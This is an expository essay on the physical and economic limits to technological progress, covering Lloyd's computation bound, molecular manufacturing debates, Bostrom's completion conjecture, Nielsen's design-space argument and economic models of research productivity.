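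One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc². Putting that into the Margolus–Levitin formula gives Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The number of gates doesn't change this total, because ten times as many gates would each get a tenth of the energy and run at a tenth of the speed.

To use all that energy, the computer could not be made of ordinary matter. Lloyd calculates that a one-litre computer using all its memory would look like a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Using it would require holding the plasma in place, loading a program into it and reading the answer.

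Errors are just as serious a problem. The computer could remove faulty bits only by radiating them through its surface, so it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, a machine the size of a laptop would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and would need the same power coming in.

Lloyd also describes a computer made of ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and electrical forces could flip each of them about 10^15 times a second, which gives 10^40 operations a second. This version could run without exploding. But reading even a hundredth of its memory through a single channel that carries a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

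Small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the energy of the interaction allows. They are still slow because nearly all of their energy is in their mass and isn't used for computing. A device can therefore reach this speed limit without being powerful.

Other physical constraints may make the ceiling lower than Lloyd thought. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the ceiling by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and by nine for serial computation. Lloyd's bound is only an upper limit, so it would remain correct even if no computer could ever do more than 10^30 operations a second.

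### Exploratory engineering

To show that something below Lloyd's upper limit is possible, somebody has to design it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a method for designing devices that nobody can make yet, which he called exploratory engineering. He starts from well-tested physics, prefers designs that are easy to analyse over those that would perform best, and leaves wide safety margins wherever the calculation is uncertain. If the analysis is right, the design sets a lower limit on what is possible, because later engineers should be able to do at least as well.

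Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation of 1903 was an early success of this kind, and Binder's fast-growing power supply follows a similar approach. The method doesn't show when a device will be built, and often doesn't show how to get from present tools to the finished device. Bostrom (1998) likewise says in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that feasibility studies can at best show what will happen if people want it to, but not when. The method can also fail completely, because wide margins protect a design from errors in quantities the designer considered, but not from an effect the designer missed.

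### The test case of molecular manufacturing

Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to factories that build objects molecule by molecule. In his design, tiny mechanical arms hold reactive molecules and press them against chosen points on a workpiece. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random in a liquid, and their own properties largely determine where they react.

Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which limits how accurately an arm can aim. The typical error in its position is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the error is about 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm should usually hit the right one.

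Drexler estimated that such factories could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours and double their own productive equipment in about the same time. He also designed mechanical logic gates that would lose less energy per operation than Landauer's bound, which is possible because they are reversible. If he was right about the factories, physics allows industrial doubling times far shorter than the months or weeks in Binder's calculations.

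In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objections to building things atom by atom with tiny machines. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and that a machine would need a separate finger to control each one, but there would not be room for so many fingers. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not always release them in the right place.

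Drexler replied that his machines would hold whole reactive molecules and would not need a finger for every atom. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers. In an exchange of letters published in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and that Drexler had not explained what could do the same chemistry without water. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor liquids.

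Smalley's argument about fingers is a weak proof of impossibility. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used a single microscope tip to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. But these experiments were slow and delicate, and they don't show that a machine could do a million such operations a second with almost no mistakes.

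His doubts about the chemistry are harder to dismiss. A design needs a working reaction for every step, and aiming the arm accurately isn't enough to ensure that. A 2006 review by the United States National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such factories. This directly challenges Drexler's claim to have found a lower bound on what the technology can do, although it doesn't show that the factories are impossible.

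Researchers have since built many things at this scale, mostly by other means. In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded long strands of DNA into chosen shapes by letting them assemble themselves in water. In 2012, Michelle Simmons's group in Australia made a transistor from one phosphorus atom, which they placed in silicon with a microscope tip. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that joined three amino acids in a fixed order, but it took hours to form each bond, while a ribosome adds several amino acids a second. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, or a dry molecular machine that can copy itself.

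Some bacteria copy themselves in as little as 20 minutes, so physics permits molecular machinery that reproduces quickly. The dispute is about whether this can be extended to hard, dry materials and a wide range of products. A good test would be a machine that places thousands of molecules in a row, with a measured error rate low enough to make useful parts. Without such a demonstration, *Nanosystems* supports the claim that molecular manufacturing may well be possible, but not a prediction that a superintelligence would have it within a year or two.

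### What it would mean to run close to the limits

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where a superintelligence advances its technology to the limits of physics. On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say that the particular technologies in their story, such as artificial ribosomes and machines that pull hydrogen out of stars, are speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would operate close to the physical limits, whatever technologies it used.

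It is sometimes reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Someone playing chess against a much stronger player can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. But the claim that a superintelligence would reach the limits of technology is unclear until someone specifies a limit. A computer that did 10^40 operations a second per kilogram would be a major achievement, yet it would still be more than ten orders of magnitude below Lloyd's bound. The claim also assumes that a superintelligence could find the designs that physics permits, which is a separate question.

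Yudkowsky and Soares add that it doesn't really matter how close a superintelligence gets to fundamental limits, because the consequences would reach beyond the Earth anyway. They are right on the narrower point that closeness doesn't matter, since a system could be far more productive than humanity without approaching any such limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that 10^40 arithmetic operations a year are physically feasible on Earth. If simulating a human brain takes 10^23 operations a year, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive.

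Even if those workers used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, their chips would have to do about 2 × 10^15 operations per joule. That is far more than present chips can do, and roughly 40 per cent of the maximum that Ho and colleagues give for 4-bit arithmetic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* is right that fundamental limits are too distant to prevent very fast growth this century, but its example requires a large share of the efficiency that present chip technology could ever reach.

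### Why exponential growth must end

Steady growth reaches even distant limits surprisingly soon. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky considers an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times as large. Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy has about 5 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's.

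The same growth takes about 234 years if the economy doubles every year, and less than 20 if it doubles every month. At the monthly rate, the speed of light limits growth long before the supply of atoms does. If energy use doubled every month, it would match the Sun's output before light that left the Sun at the start reached the nearest other star.

Expansion into space can't keep up with exponential growth for long. Bostrom notes that a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. If matter is spread evenly, the civilisation's resources grow at a rate of 3/t a year after t years, which is 2 per cent after 150 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used a related argument to calculate that no civilisation can keep doubling its computing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than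 600 years (reported in Vinding 2017, *The future of growth*).

On Earth, heat sets an earlier limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, its surface must get warmer. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at about its historical rate, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. The same holds for fusion and any other energy produced on the planet.

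Growth could also end long before technology reaches its limits. Karnofsky describes three possible futures, in which growth fades away, accelerates until it hits the limits, or stops in a catastrophe. Vinding thinks growth may already have peaked, since the world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3 per cent more recently. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence against endless growth, but it is no evidence that a mature technology will follow.

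### Whether value needs matter

Economists reasonably object to counting atoms, because GDP measures the value of what people buy, and a better song or medicine can be worth more without containing more matter. Cato Unbound's *How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (2021) describes how rich economies use less material and energy for each unit of GDP. C4SS's *Misunderstanding “Infinite Growth”* quotes Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley's argument that there are "virtually infinite ways to arrange those atoms", and so immense possibilities for new value.

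The enormous number of possible arrangements doesn't show how valuable the best one is. Most arrangements are useless, and many of the useful ones do the same job. For growth to continue, people would have to keep finding arrangements that they value more than everything that came before. If energy use stayed fixed while the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, after 1,000 years producing each unit of value would have to take about one 400-millionth of the energy it takes today.

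Karnofsky takes up the objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world economy, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each get a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach even that much value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but at this growth rate the error adds only about 116 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better still.

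He admits that this is not a proof. Someone could in principle discover an experience that people value more than all of this, and GDP would then keep rising. Manheim and Sandberg (2021) argue that even value in a much broader sense has an upper limit, though a far larger one, because physics limits information and any being that values things is physical. Their argument depends on current physics being roughly right. The limits on energy and computation do too, but they don't depend on any assumption about what people could come to value.

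## What it would mean to exhaust the possible technologies

Physics limits what any device can do, but somebody still has to find the devices. The prediction that a superintelligent civilisation will run out of things to invent is a claim about that search. Bostrom has given the best-known argument that the search will eventually succeed, and Nielsen has made what looks like the opposite claim.

### Bostrom's conjecture and its condition

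Bostrom (2009) states the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*: if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He uses "technology" to mean any useful information that people pass on to each other, so it includes double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

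He argues that most capabilities can be reached by several routes. If nobody funds research on one route, researchers may still reach the capability while working on something else, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In a footnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. How people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the box will fill if they keep pouring.

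Continued research is sure to produce every possible technology only if it keeps covering all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities, and each one that is still missing has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Getting all of them takes about 750 years on average. With a million capabilities it takes about 1,400 years, so multiplying the number of capabilities by a thousand less than doubles the time. But suppose the chance for one neglected capability starts at 1 per cent a year and falls steadily, halving every century, because people lose interest or forget the necessary skills. Then there is about a 24 per cent chance that it never arrives, however long other research continues.

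The conjecture needs the same reservation that Bostrom attaches to a claim elsewhere in the paper. He argues that a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering will eventually break out of the cycle, unless its chance of doing so falls towards zero fast enough.

Bostrom also names two ways the conjecture could be false. Physics might allow some capability that is too hard to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might never develop something important that they could, even though research continues. The condition that research continues could also fail. Bostrom imagines a very stable political system that uses surveillance to preserve the status quo, which could keep technology at one level for a long time.

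Later versions are often looser. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) says that people will develop "all possible general useful technologies" unless civilisation collapses. That is a bolder claim, because a civilisation can give up research without collapsing. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends the claim to "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". An earlier version included Bostrom's words "important basic", but the edit history shows that somebody deleted them. Bostrom's "whole panoply" remark to Shah is looser still.

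### Counting the designs

Nielsen bases his claim on how quickly the number of possible designs grows as they become more complex. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, and living cells mostly use 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids, which is fairly short for a protein, has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130.

One molecule of each sequence would together weigh about 10^107 kilograms, while the ordinary matter in the observable universe weighs around 10^53 kilograms. Listing the sequences on a computer is also infeasible. Suppose the computer erases just one bit for each sequence it considers. By Landauer's bound, all the energy the Sun emits in a billion years would be enough for about 4 × 10^63 erasures at 300 kelvin, or one sequence in every 3 × 10^66.

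A reversible computer could avoid the erasures, but the limit on the speed of computation would still apply. Even if it started with a billion years' worth of sunlight and used all of it for computing, it could take only about 2 × 10^93 steps in the next billion years, which is too few by a factor of more than 10^36.

Extra energy barely helps, because each additional amino acid multiplies the number of sequences by 20. At one erasure per sequence, the Sun's output over a billion years would cover every chain of up to 48 amino acids, and a trillion trillion Suns would cover chains of up to 67. Simple designs could be exhausted, since the same output from one Sun would cover everything that can be specified with 211 yes-or-no choices. Nielsen's claim allows for this difference, since he says that even if the course of discovery were nearly inevitable low in the technology tree, it almost certainly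 wouldn't be higher up.

### Designs, capabilities and performance

Nielsen is clearly right if exhausting the possible technologies means making every design. But it could also mean reaching every capability, or coming close to the best possible performance on every measure. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines technological maturity roughly in this last sense, as having capabilities that bring productivity and control over nature close to their feasible maximum.

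| Meaning of "exhaust" | Is it possible? | Bostrom's position | Nielsen's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every design | Only for very simple designs | The 2009 conjecture does not require it | Correct |
| Reach every capability | Depends on what counts as one capability | Claims it for "important basic" ones | The number of designs does not settle it |
| Come near the best value on each measure | Plausible where physics sets a clear ceiling | Close to the 2013 definition of maturity | Can be true at the same time |

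A 2001 experiment shows that people may need to try only a tiny fraction of the possible designs to reach a capability. The biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for ones that could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families and estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 binds ATP. There are about 10^104 sequences of that length, so some 10^93 of them should bind ATP. Nobody will ever make more than a negligible fraction of these, but a few are enough to provide the capability.

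But binding ATP is fairly easy for a protein. If only one sequence in 10^70 had some other capability, a random search using the Sun's output for a billion years would almost certainly miss it. Researchers would need a theory to narrow the search, or simpler proteins that already did the job badly and could be improved. If neither existed, the capability would fall under Bostrom's first kind of exception, in which physics allows a capability but it stays out of reach.

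It is easier to judge how much a technology can still improve when physics limits its performance. Once an engine reaches 95 per cent of its Carnot limit, later engines can get at most about 5 per cent more work from the same heat, even if many designs remain untried. But in medicine, nobody knows what most of the limits are. Most useful products also have to do well on several measures at once. A battery should store a lot of energy, charge quickly, last for years and cost little, and knowing the best result on each measure separately doesn't tell us much about the best compromise. Ten measures with ten levels each give ten billion combinations.

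### Capabilities nobody has thought to want

Bostrom's 2009 conjecture and Nielsen's claim are easy to reconcile for capabilities people can name in advance. Someone who wants cheap energy storage or a cure for a known disease can keep looking, and any of a vast number of designs might work. The two claims conflict over capabilities that nobody has thought to want.

Laboratories can already order DNA for most chosen proteins of 100 units and have bacteria make them, so in a way they have access to nearly all of the 10^130 sequences. But suppose one of those proteins would give people a new sense, or cure a condition that everybody regards as a normal part of life. A laboratory could make it tomorrow, but people would still lack the capability because nobody would know which sequence to order or what to test it for.

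Bostrom's argument from many routes is weakest here. Even if a tiny effort would be enough, somebody still has to make it, and anyone who finds a technology indirectly has to notice what they have found.

Accidents sometimes reveal unexpected capabilities. Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers thought that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would add to the explosion. The other kind, lithium-7, turned into tritium much faster than they expected, and the bomb released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 6 million. They found this effect without looking for it because they were already testing bombs that contained lithium. Such an accident is much less likely in parts of the design space where nobody is working.

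The word "important" could make the conjecture impossible to refute. If people call a capability important only after they have obtained it, no important capability can be missing. A fair test would need a standard of importance that doesn't depend on what a civilisation wants. Extra years of healthy life might be one, although that standard would leave out anything whose value people can't yet recognise.

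Nielsen's argument also has a gap. He concludes from the size of the design space that it matters a great deal which ideas and institutions guide exploration. But the choice of path would matter much less if nearly every path led to the same capabilities through different designs. His conclusion requires the capabilities to depend on the path too, and the number of designs can't establish that.

### Whether useful discoveries run out

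The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious case for endless discovery in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that, with the right knowledge, people could achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. If no knowledge could ever bring about some transformations that the laws allowed, that would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one.

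Deutsch's argument gives Bostrom only part of what he needs. If it is right, every capability that physics allows could be achieved with the right knowledge, but it doesn't follow that anyone will find that knowledge. Deutsch also rejects the idea of a finished state, because he thinks solutions always lead to new problems. He adds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since anyone who could would already have it.

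The online note *thinking (ever better) will continue* similarly treats "how should one think?" as an infinite problem, and building useful technologies as another. Mathematics, for example, doesn't seem to be running out of interesting problems. On this view, a civilisation would never reach a point where superintelligence was complete and it could simply enjoy the results.

The author concedes that energy use and computing might grow in a burst and then slow down, and that intelligence might do something similar. In a footnote, he or she guesses that the end of this process is more than 10^10 years away at the 2024 rate of thinking. At a million times that rate, 10^10 years of thinking would take 10,000 years, and at a billion times it would take ten. So the guess doesn't rule out an early end if thinking becomes fast enough.

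With finite resources, discovery can't go on forever. Bostrom notes that any closed system with a finite number of states must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself. But this limit is too remote to matter in practice, because a single gigabyte of computer memory has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible states.

In *Investigations* (2000), the biologist Stuart Kauffman discusses the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists. Every new thing adds to that set, so inventions make other inventions possible. He has also argued that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. People use screwdrivers to turn screws, open tins of paint and wedge doors, and new uses appear whenever new objects do. If he is right, no complete list of capabilities exists for a civilisation to work through.

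But most uses of a screwdriver rely on a few physical actions, such as twisting, levering and scratching. A civilisation could master all of these and go on finding new uses for centuries. So Kauffman could be right about uses and Bostrom about "basic" capabilities. Their disagreement is hard to settle because neither has given a rule for counting.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of items being combined. Twenty items can form about a million combinations, and forty about a trillion. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as pairs of old ones. He concluded that potential ideas soon become too numerous to develop, so growth may be limited by people's capacity to turn them into usable ones. Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Kauffman (2020) studied a model in which larger groups of items can also combine. In this model,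 the number of items typically grows slowly for a long time and then suddenly explodes.

These models count new items without measuring how much each is worth. They also must assume a rate at which combinations succeed, and if that rate falls as quickly as the number of combinations rises, the explosion disappears. Francesca Tria and colleagues (2014) proposed a model in which each novelty opens the way to others but people also tend to repeat what they already know. When repetition is the stronger tendency, new things never stop appearing, but they become rarer. If novelties grow with the square root of attempts, for example, 100 times as many attempts produce only ten times as many novelties. The pattern of increasingly rare novelties matches records of the words in books and the songs people listen to.

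The opposite view is that the number of important discoveries is limited. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that some sciences have a bounded subject, as geography does, and can largely complete their work. He thought molecular biology was well on its way to doing so. He also expected comfortable societies to lose the drive to make progress. If they did, Bostrom's conjecture would not apply, because it is conditional on scientific and technological development continuing.

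The journalist John Horgan extended the argument in *The End of Science* (1996). He thought that scientists had already found the great principles, including evolution by natural selection, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang, and that what remained was mostly detail, or speculation that no experiment could settle.

Past predictions that physics was nearly complete have failed. In 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Such a prediction could still come true eventually, because there may be only one set of fundamental laws, and people can discover it only once.

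Invention could continue after fundamental discovery ended. Stent published his book before biologists had learned to cut and join DNA at will, read long sequences of it quickly, or edit genes with CRISPR. Even if he was right that biologists already knew the main principles, most of their technical capabilities came later. Horgan directed his argument at pure science and allowed that applied science could continue for a long time.

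Hanson's version also covers practical knowledge. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he expects returns to discovery to diminish until our very distant descendants know nearly everything worth knowing and important discoveries are rare. He presents this as likely but does not prove it.

Hanson and Deutsch could both be right. Suppose discoveries never end, but each is worth half as much as the one before. All of them together are then worth only twice as much as the first, and the first ten provide 99.9 per cent of that total. If instead the second discovery is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total has no upper limit. Even then, the first million discoveries are together worth about 14 times as much as the first one, and the next million add only 0.7 times its value. So even if we knew that discovery never ends, we would know very little about whether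 later discoveries would change the world.

How quickly the value of new discoveries falls depends on [how much more a larger search can find], and a sudden breakthrough could interrupt either a fast or a slow decline. Bostrom's conjecture depends on whether the valuable discoveries lie where people are likely to look.

### How history decides where people look

People search for new technologies mostly near the ones they already have. They combine existing parts, use the skills and instruments of their time, and follow earlier successes. A simple model shows when this can leave a whole direction unexplored. Suppose research can go in direction A or B, and each has one project so far. The third project goes to A, so A leads two to one.

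If each new project chooses a direction with a probability proportional to the number of past projects there, B is certain to get another project eventually. This may take a very long time, but Bostrom's box still fills. If past success attracts people more strongly, so that the probabilities are proportional to the squares of those numbers, there is about a 54 per cent chance that B never gets another project, even if research continues for ever. The conjecture's condition holds in both cases, but people are certain to return to B only in the first.

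Nuclear power shows how an early choice can affect which designs get developed. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors cooled with ordinary water came to dominate largely because the United States Navy had developed them early for submarines, although other types might have been better. All of these reactors produce electricity from fission, so the choice did not remove that capability, but people may have lost the improvements that decades of work on the alternatives would have brought.

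History can also affect which capabilities people reach. In 2006, the economist Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak published a computer experiment that built logic circuits by combining simpler ones at random. The program kept any circuit that met a need on its list and could use it as a part in later circuits. In some runs it produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. A circuit with the same number of inputs and outputs could behave in more than 10^177,000 different ways, so blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding one that adds. But when Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the program failed to meet the complicated ones. A civilisation may likewise fail to reach a capability because it never wanted the simpler things that lead to it.

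*How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists inventions that people could perhaps have made much earlier. The person who started the list had not checked its examples. Small paper lanterns apparently flew on hot air before AD 200, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. People in the Americas made wheeled toys, perhaps as early as 1500 BC, but did not use wheels for serious transport until much later. One participant points out that a wheelbarrow is useful even on a building site, so a lack of good roads may not explain the delay.

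If the examples are right, they support Bostrom's view that people tend to develop neglected capabilities eventually, but they also show that this can take centuries after the necessary parts exist. The list is also biased in his favour, because it can include only inventions that somebody eventually made.

Much more research would shorten such waits. With a billion AI researchers, a direction that received a billionth of the effort would still have one full-time worker. This would make the "tiny effort" in Bostrom's argument much easier to supply. A billion researchers would help less if they were copies of a few systems with the same ideas about what is worth trying, or if one authority decided what they worked on.

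In his 2014 talk, Bostrom applies the conjecture to molecular nanotechnology, which could be very useful but very dangerous. If people will develop every such technology sooner or later, they can choose only the order. He suggests that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because it could remove the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the risks of AI. If Nielsen is right about capabilities as well as designs, people could also leave some dangerous technologies permanently undiscovered.

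A large search could most plausibly miss a technology that requires a long series of unlikely steps, each of little use by itself. It is much less plausible that it would miss Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", which would be simple enough to lie in the small part of the design space that the search can cover.

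## How much further search can find

A billion AI researchers could test far more designs than people ever have. The benefit would depend on how good the untried designs are and whether the researchers can find the good ones without trying all the rest.

### The best of N draws

Some economists model invention as a lottery. A researcher draws a design at random, finds out how good it is, and keeps it only if it beats the best one so far. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw has a quality of at least x. The best of N draws falls short of x only if every draw does, which has the probability

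(1 − F(x))^N.

This is close to 1 if F(x) is much smaller than 1/N, and close to 0 if F(x) is much larger. The best of N draws therefore usually lies near the quality at which F(x) = 1/N. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version of this for any continuous distribution. Solving for x shows how the best result grows:

- If quality has an exponential tail, F(x) = e^(−x), the best result is about ln N.
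- If it follows a power law with exponent 2, F(x) = 1/x², the best result is about √N.
- If it has a ceiling at 1 and every value below that is equally likely, F(x) = 1 − x, the best result is about 1 − 1/N.

The table compares a million draws with a trillion, and adds two common distributions that lie in between. The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

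| Distribution of quality | Best of 10^6 | Best of 10^12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 | 0.0001% |
| Normal | 4.8 | 7.0 | 1.5× |
| Exponential | 13.8 | 27.6 | 2× |
| Lognormal | 116 | 1,135 | 10× |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000× |

A search a million times as large may achieve almost nothing or transform a technology, depending on how much better the rarest designs are than those already found. Nobody can estimate this from past results with much confidence, because sampling a million designs gives little evidence about designs so good that only one in a trillion matches them.

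A technology with a ceiling may still have a lot of room to improve. Suppose a design has 20 features, each of which misses its ideal value by a random amount between 0 and 1, and the design is only as good as its worst feature. The best of a million designs would still have a worst error of about 0.5. The best of a trillion would have a worst error of about 0.25, and reaching 0.01 would take about 10^40 designs.

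Improvements become rarer as the search goes on, whatever the distribution. After N draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/N on average. To have an even chance of beating its best design, a laboratory has to test as many new designs as it has already tested.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) used a model of this kind to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply. If the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the extra draws exactly offset the falling chance that each one beats the record. Steady economic growth also needs a power-law tail in this model. With an exponent of 2, 4 per cent more draws each year make productivity grow by 2 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, the same draws add a fixed amount to productivity each year, so the percentage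 growth rate falls towards zero.

### Drawing combinations instead of single designs

Jones found it uncomfortable to have to assume a power law. He also thought Kortum's model left out something that other economists had emphasised, which is that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. In his own model, ideas are recipes, and each ingredient is either in a recipe or not. With N ingredients there are 2^N recipes. If their quality has an exponential tail, the best one has a quality of about

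ln(2^N) = 0.69N,

which grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 is enough to double the best result. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity, and no power law is needed.

How much a civilisation gains from far more research depends heavily on what each unit of research does. Suppose AI makes the total amount of research a million times larger. If each unit tests one design, going from a million tests to a trillion doubles the best result. If each unit instead adds one ingredient and reveals the value of everything that can be made with it, the best result becomes a million times better. Both calculations assume that the distribution of design values has the same exponential tail.

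Jones's result requires the number of ingredients that researchers have fully explored to keep growing exponentially, which in his model happens because the population grows. It also requires the distribution of quality to have a tail of the right thickness. With a normal distribution, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients, while with a lognormal one, growth accelerates without limit. With a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner than the normal's, productivity rises by only the same amount each year, even when researchers search combinations. Finally, the result requires that quality have no ceiling, so where physics sets one, the model can apply only until technology gets close to it.

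He also assumes that the quality of each recipe is independent of the quality of the others, although recipes that share most of their ingredients will often be similar in quality. He expects the result to hold if such correlations fade quickly, but leaves the question for later work.

The hardest condition to meet is that somebody has to evaluate every recipe. Adding the 301st ingredient creates about 2 × 10^90 new recipes, far more than an ordinary computer could list with all the energy the Sun emits in a billion years. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at a glance. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most of them are like chicken ice cream. Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the move that a computer selects after searching billions of positions a second, though they consider very few positions themselves.

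Researchers may well work this way, but then they are not sampling at random, and the growth in Jones's model comes from their ability to recognise bad ideas without testing them. It is less plausible that they can do this for medicines than for ice cream.

Jones offers patents as evidence for his model over Kortum's. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But by 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to Americans. In Kortum's model, a rise on that scale should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, but it didn't. In Jones's model, each patent is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. Jones acknowledges that changes in patent law may explain part of the rise.

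### What more research has bought so far

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much progress a given amount of research has produced. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. They usually calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For medicines they count new drugs, and for diseases they count years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by roughly equal amounts each decade.

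| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
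| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

The sizes of these falls depend on what counts as research. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which companies and spending are included. The crop figures cover only research on seeds. Adding research on pests and weeds makes the falls much smaller, and for cotton the result becomes a rise of about two thirds. For cancer and heart disease, the table measures effort by the number of publications about clinical trials. For each such publication on cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But cancer research had become more productive in the decade before 1985.

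The lottery model predicts falling research productivity, even with a power law. A team of constant size that has worked for ten years adds a tenth to its total number of draws in the next year, but after a hundred years it adds only a hundredth. So falling productivity doesn't show that a much larger search would achieve little. A better way to judge what it would achieve is to compare the growth rates of research and its results. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent, so each doubling of research came with about five doublings of transistors. Corn yields grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year while research grew by 7.8 per cent, so each doubling of research came with about a fifth of a doubling in yields.

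Research productivity fell steeply in both fields, but if those ratios held, ten times as much cumulative research would multiply the number of transistors by more than 100,000 and corn yields by only 1.6. Neither ratio has to hold in future, because a field can progress steadily until it nears a ceiling.

### Disputes about the record

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Alexey Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on what counts as one idea. Chip research became 18 times less productive if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years for medicine. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey make a similar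 point in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022). They would have objected much less if the paper had been titled "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", which Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest might be more accurate.

The objection is right about the word "ideas", but it matters less for predicting what more research would achieve. Under either definition, doubling the number of transistors on a chip in two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

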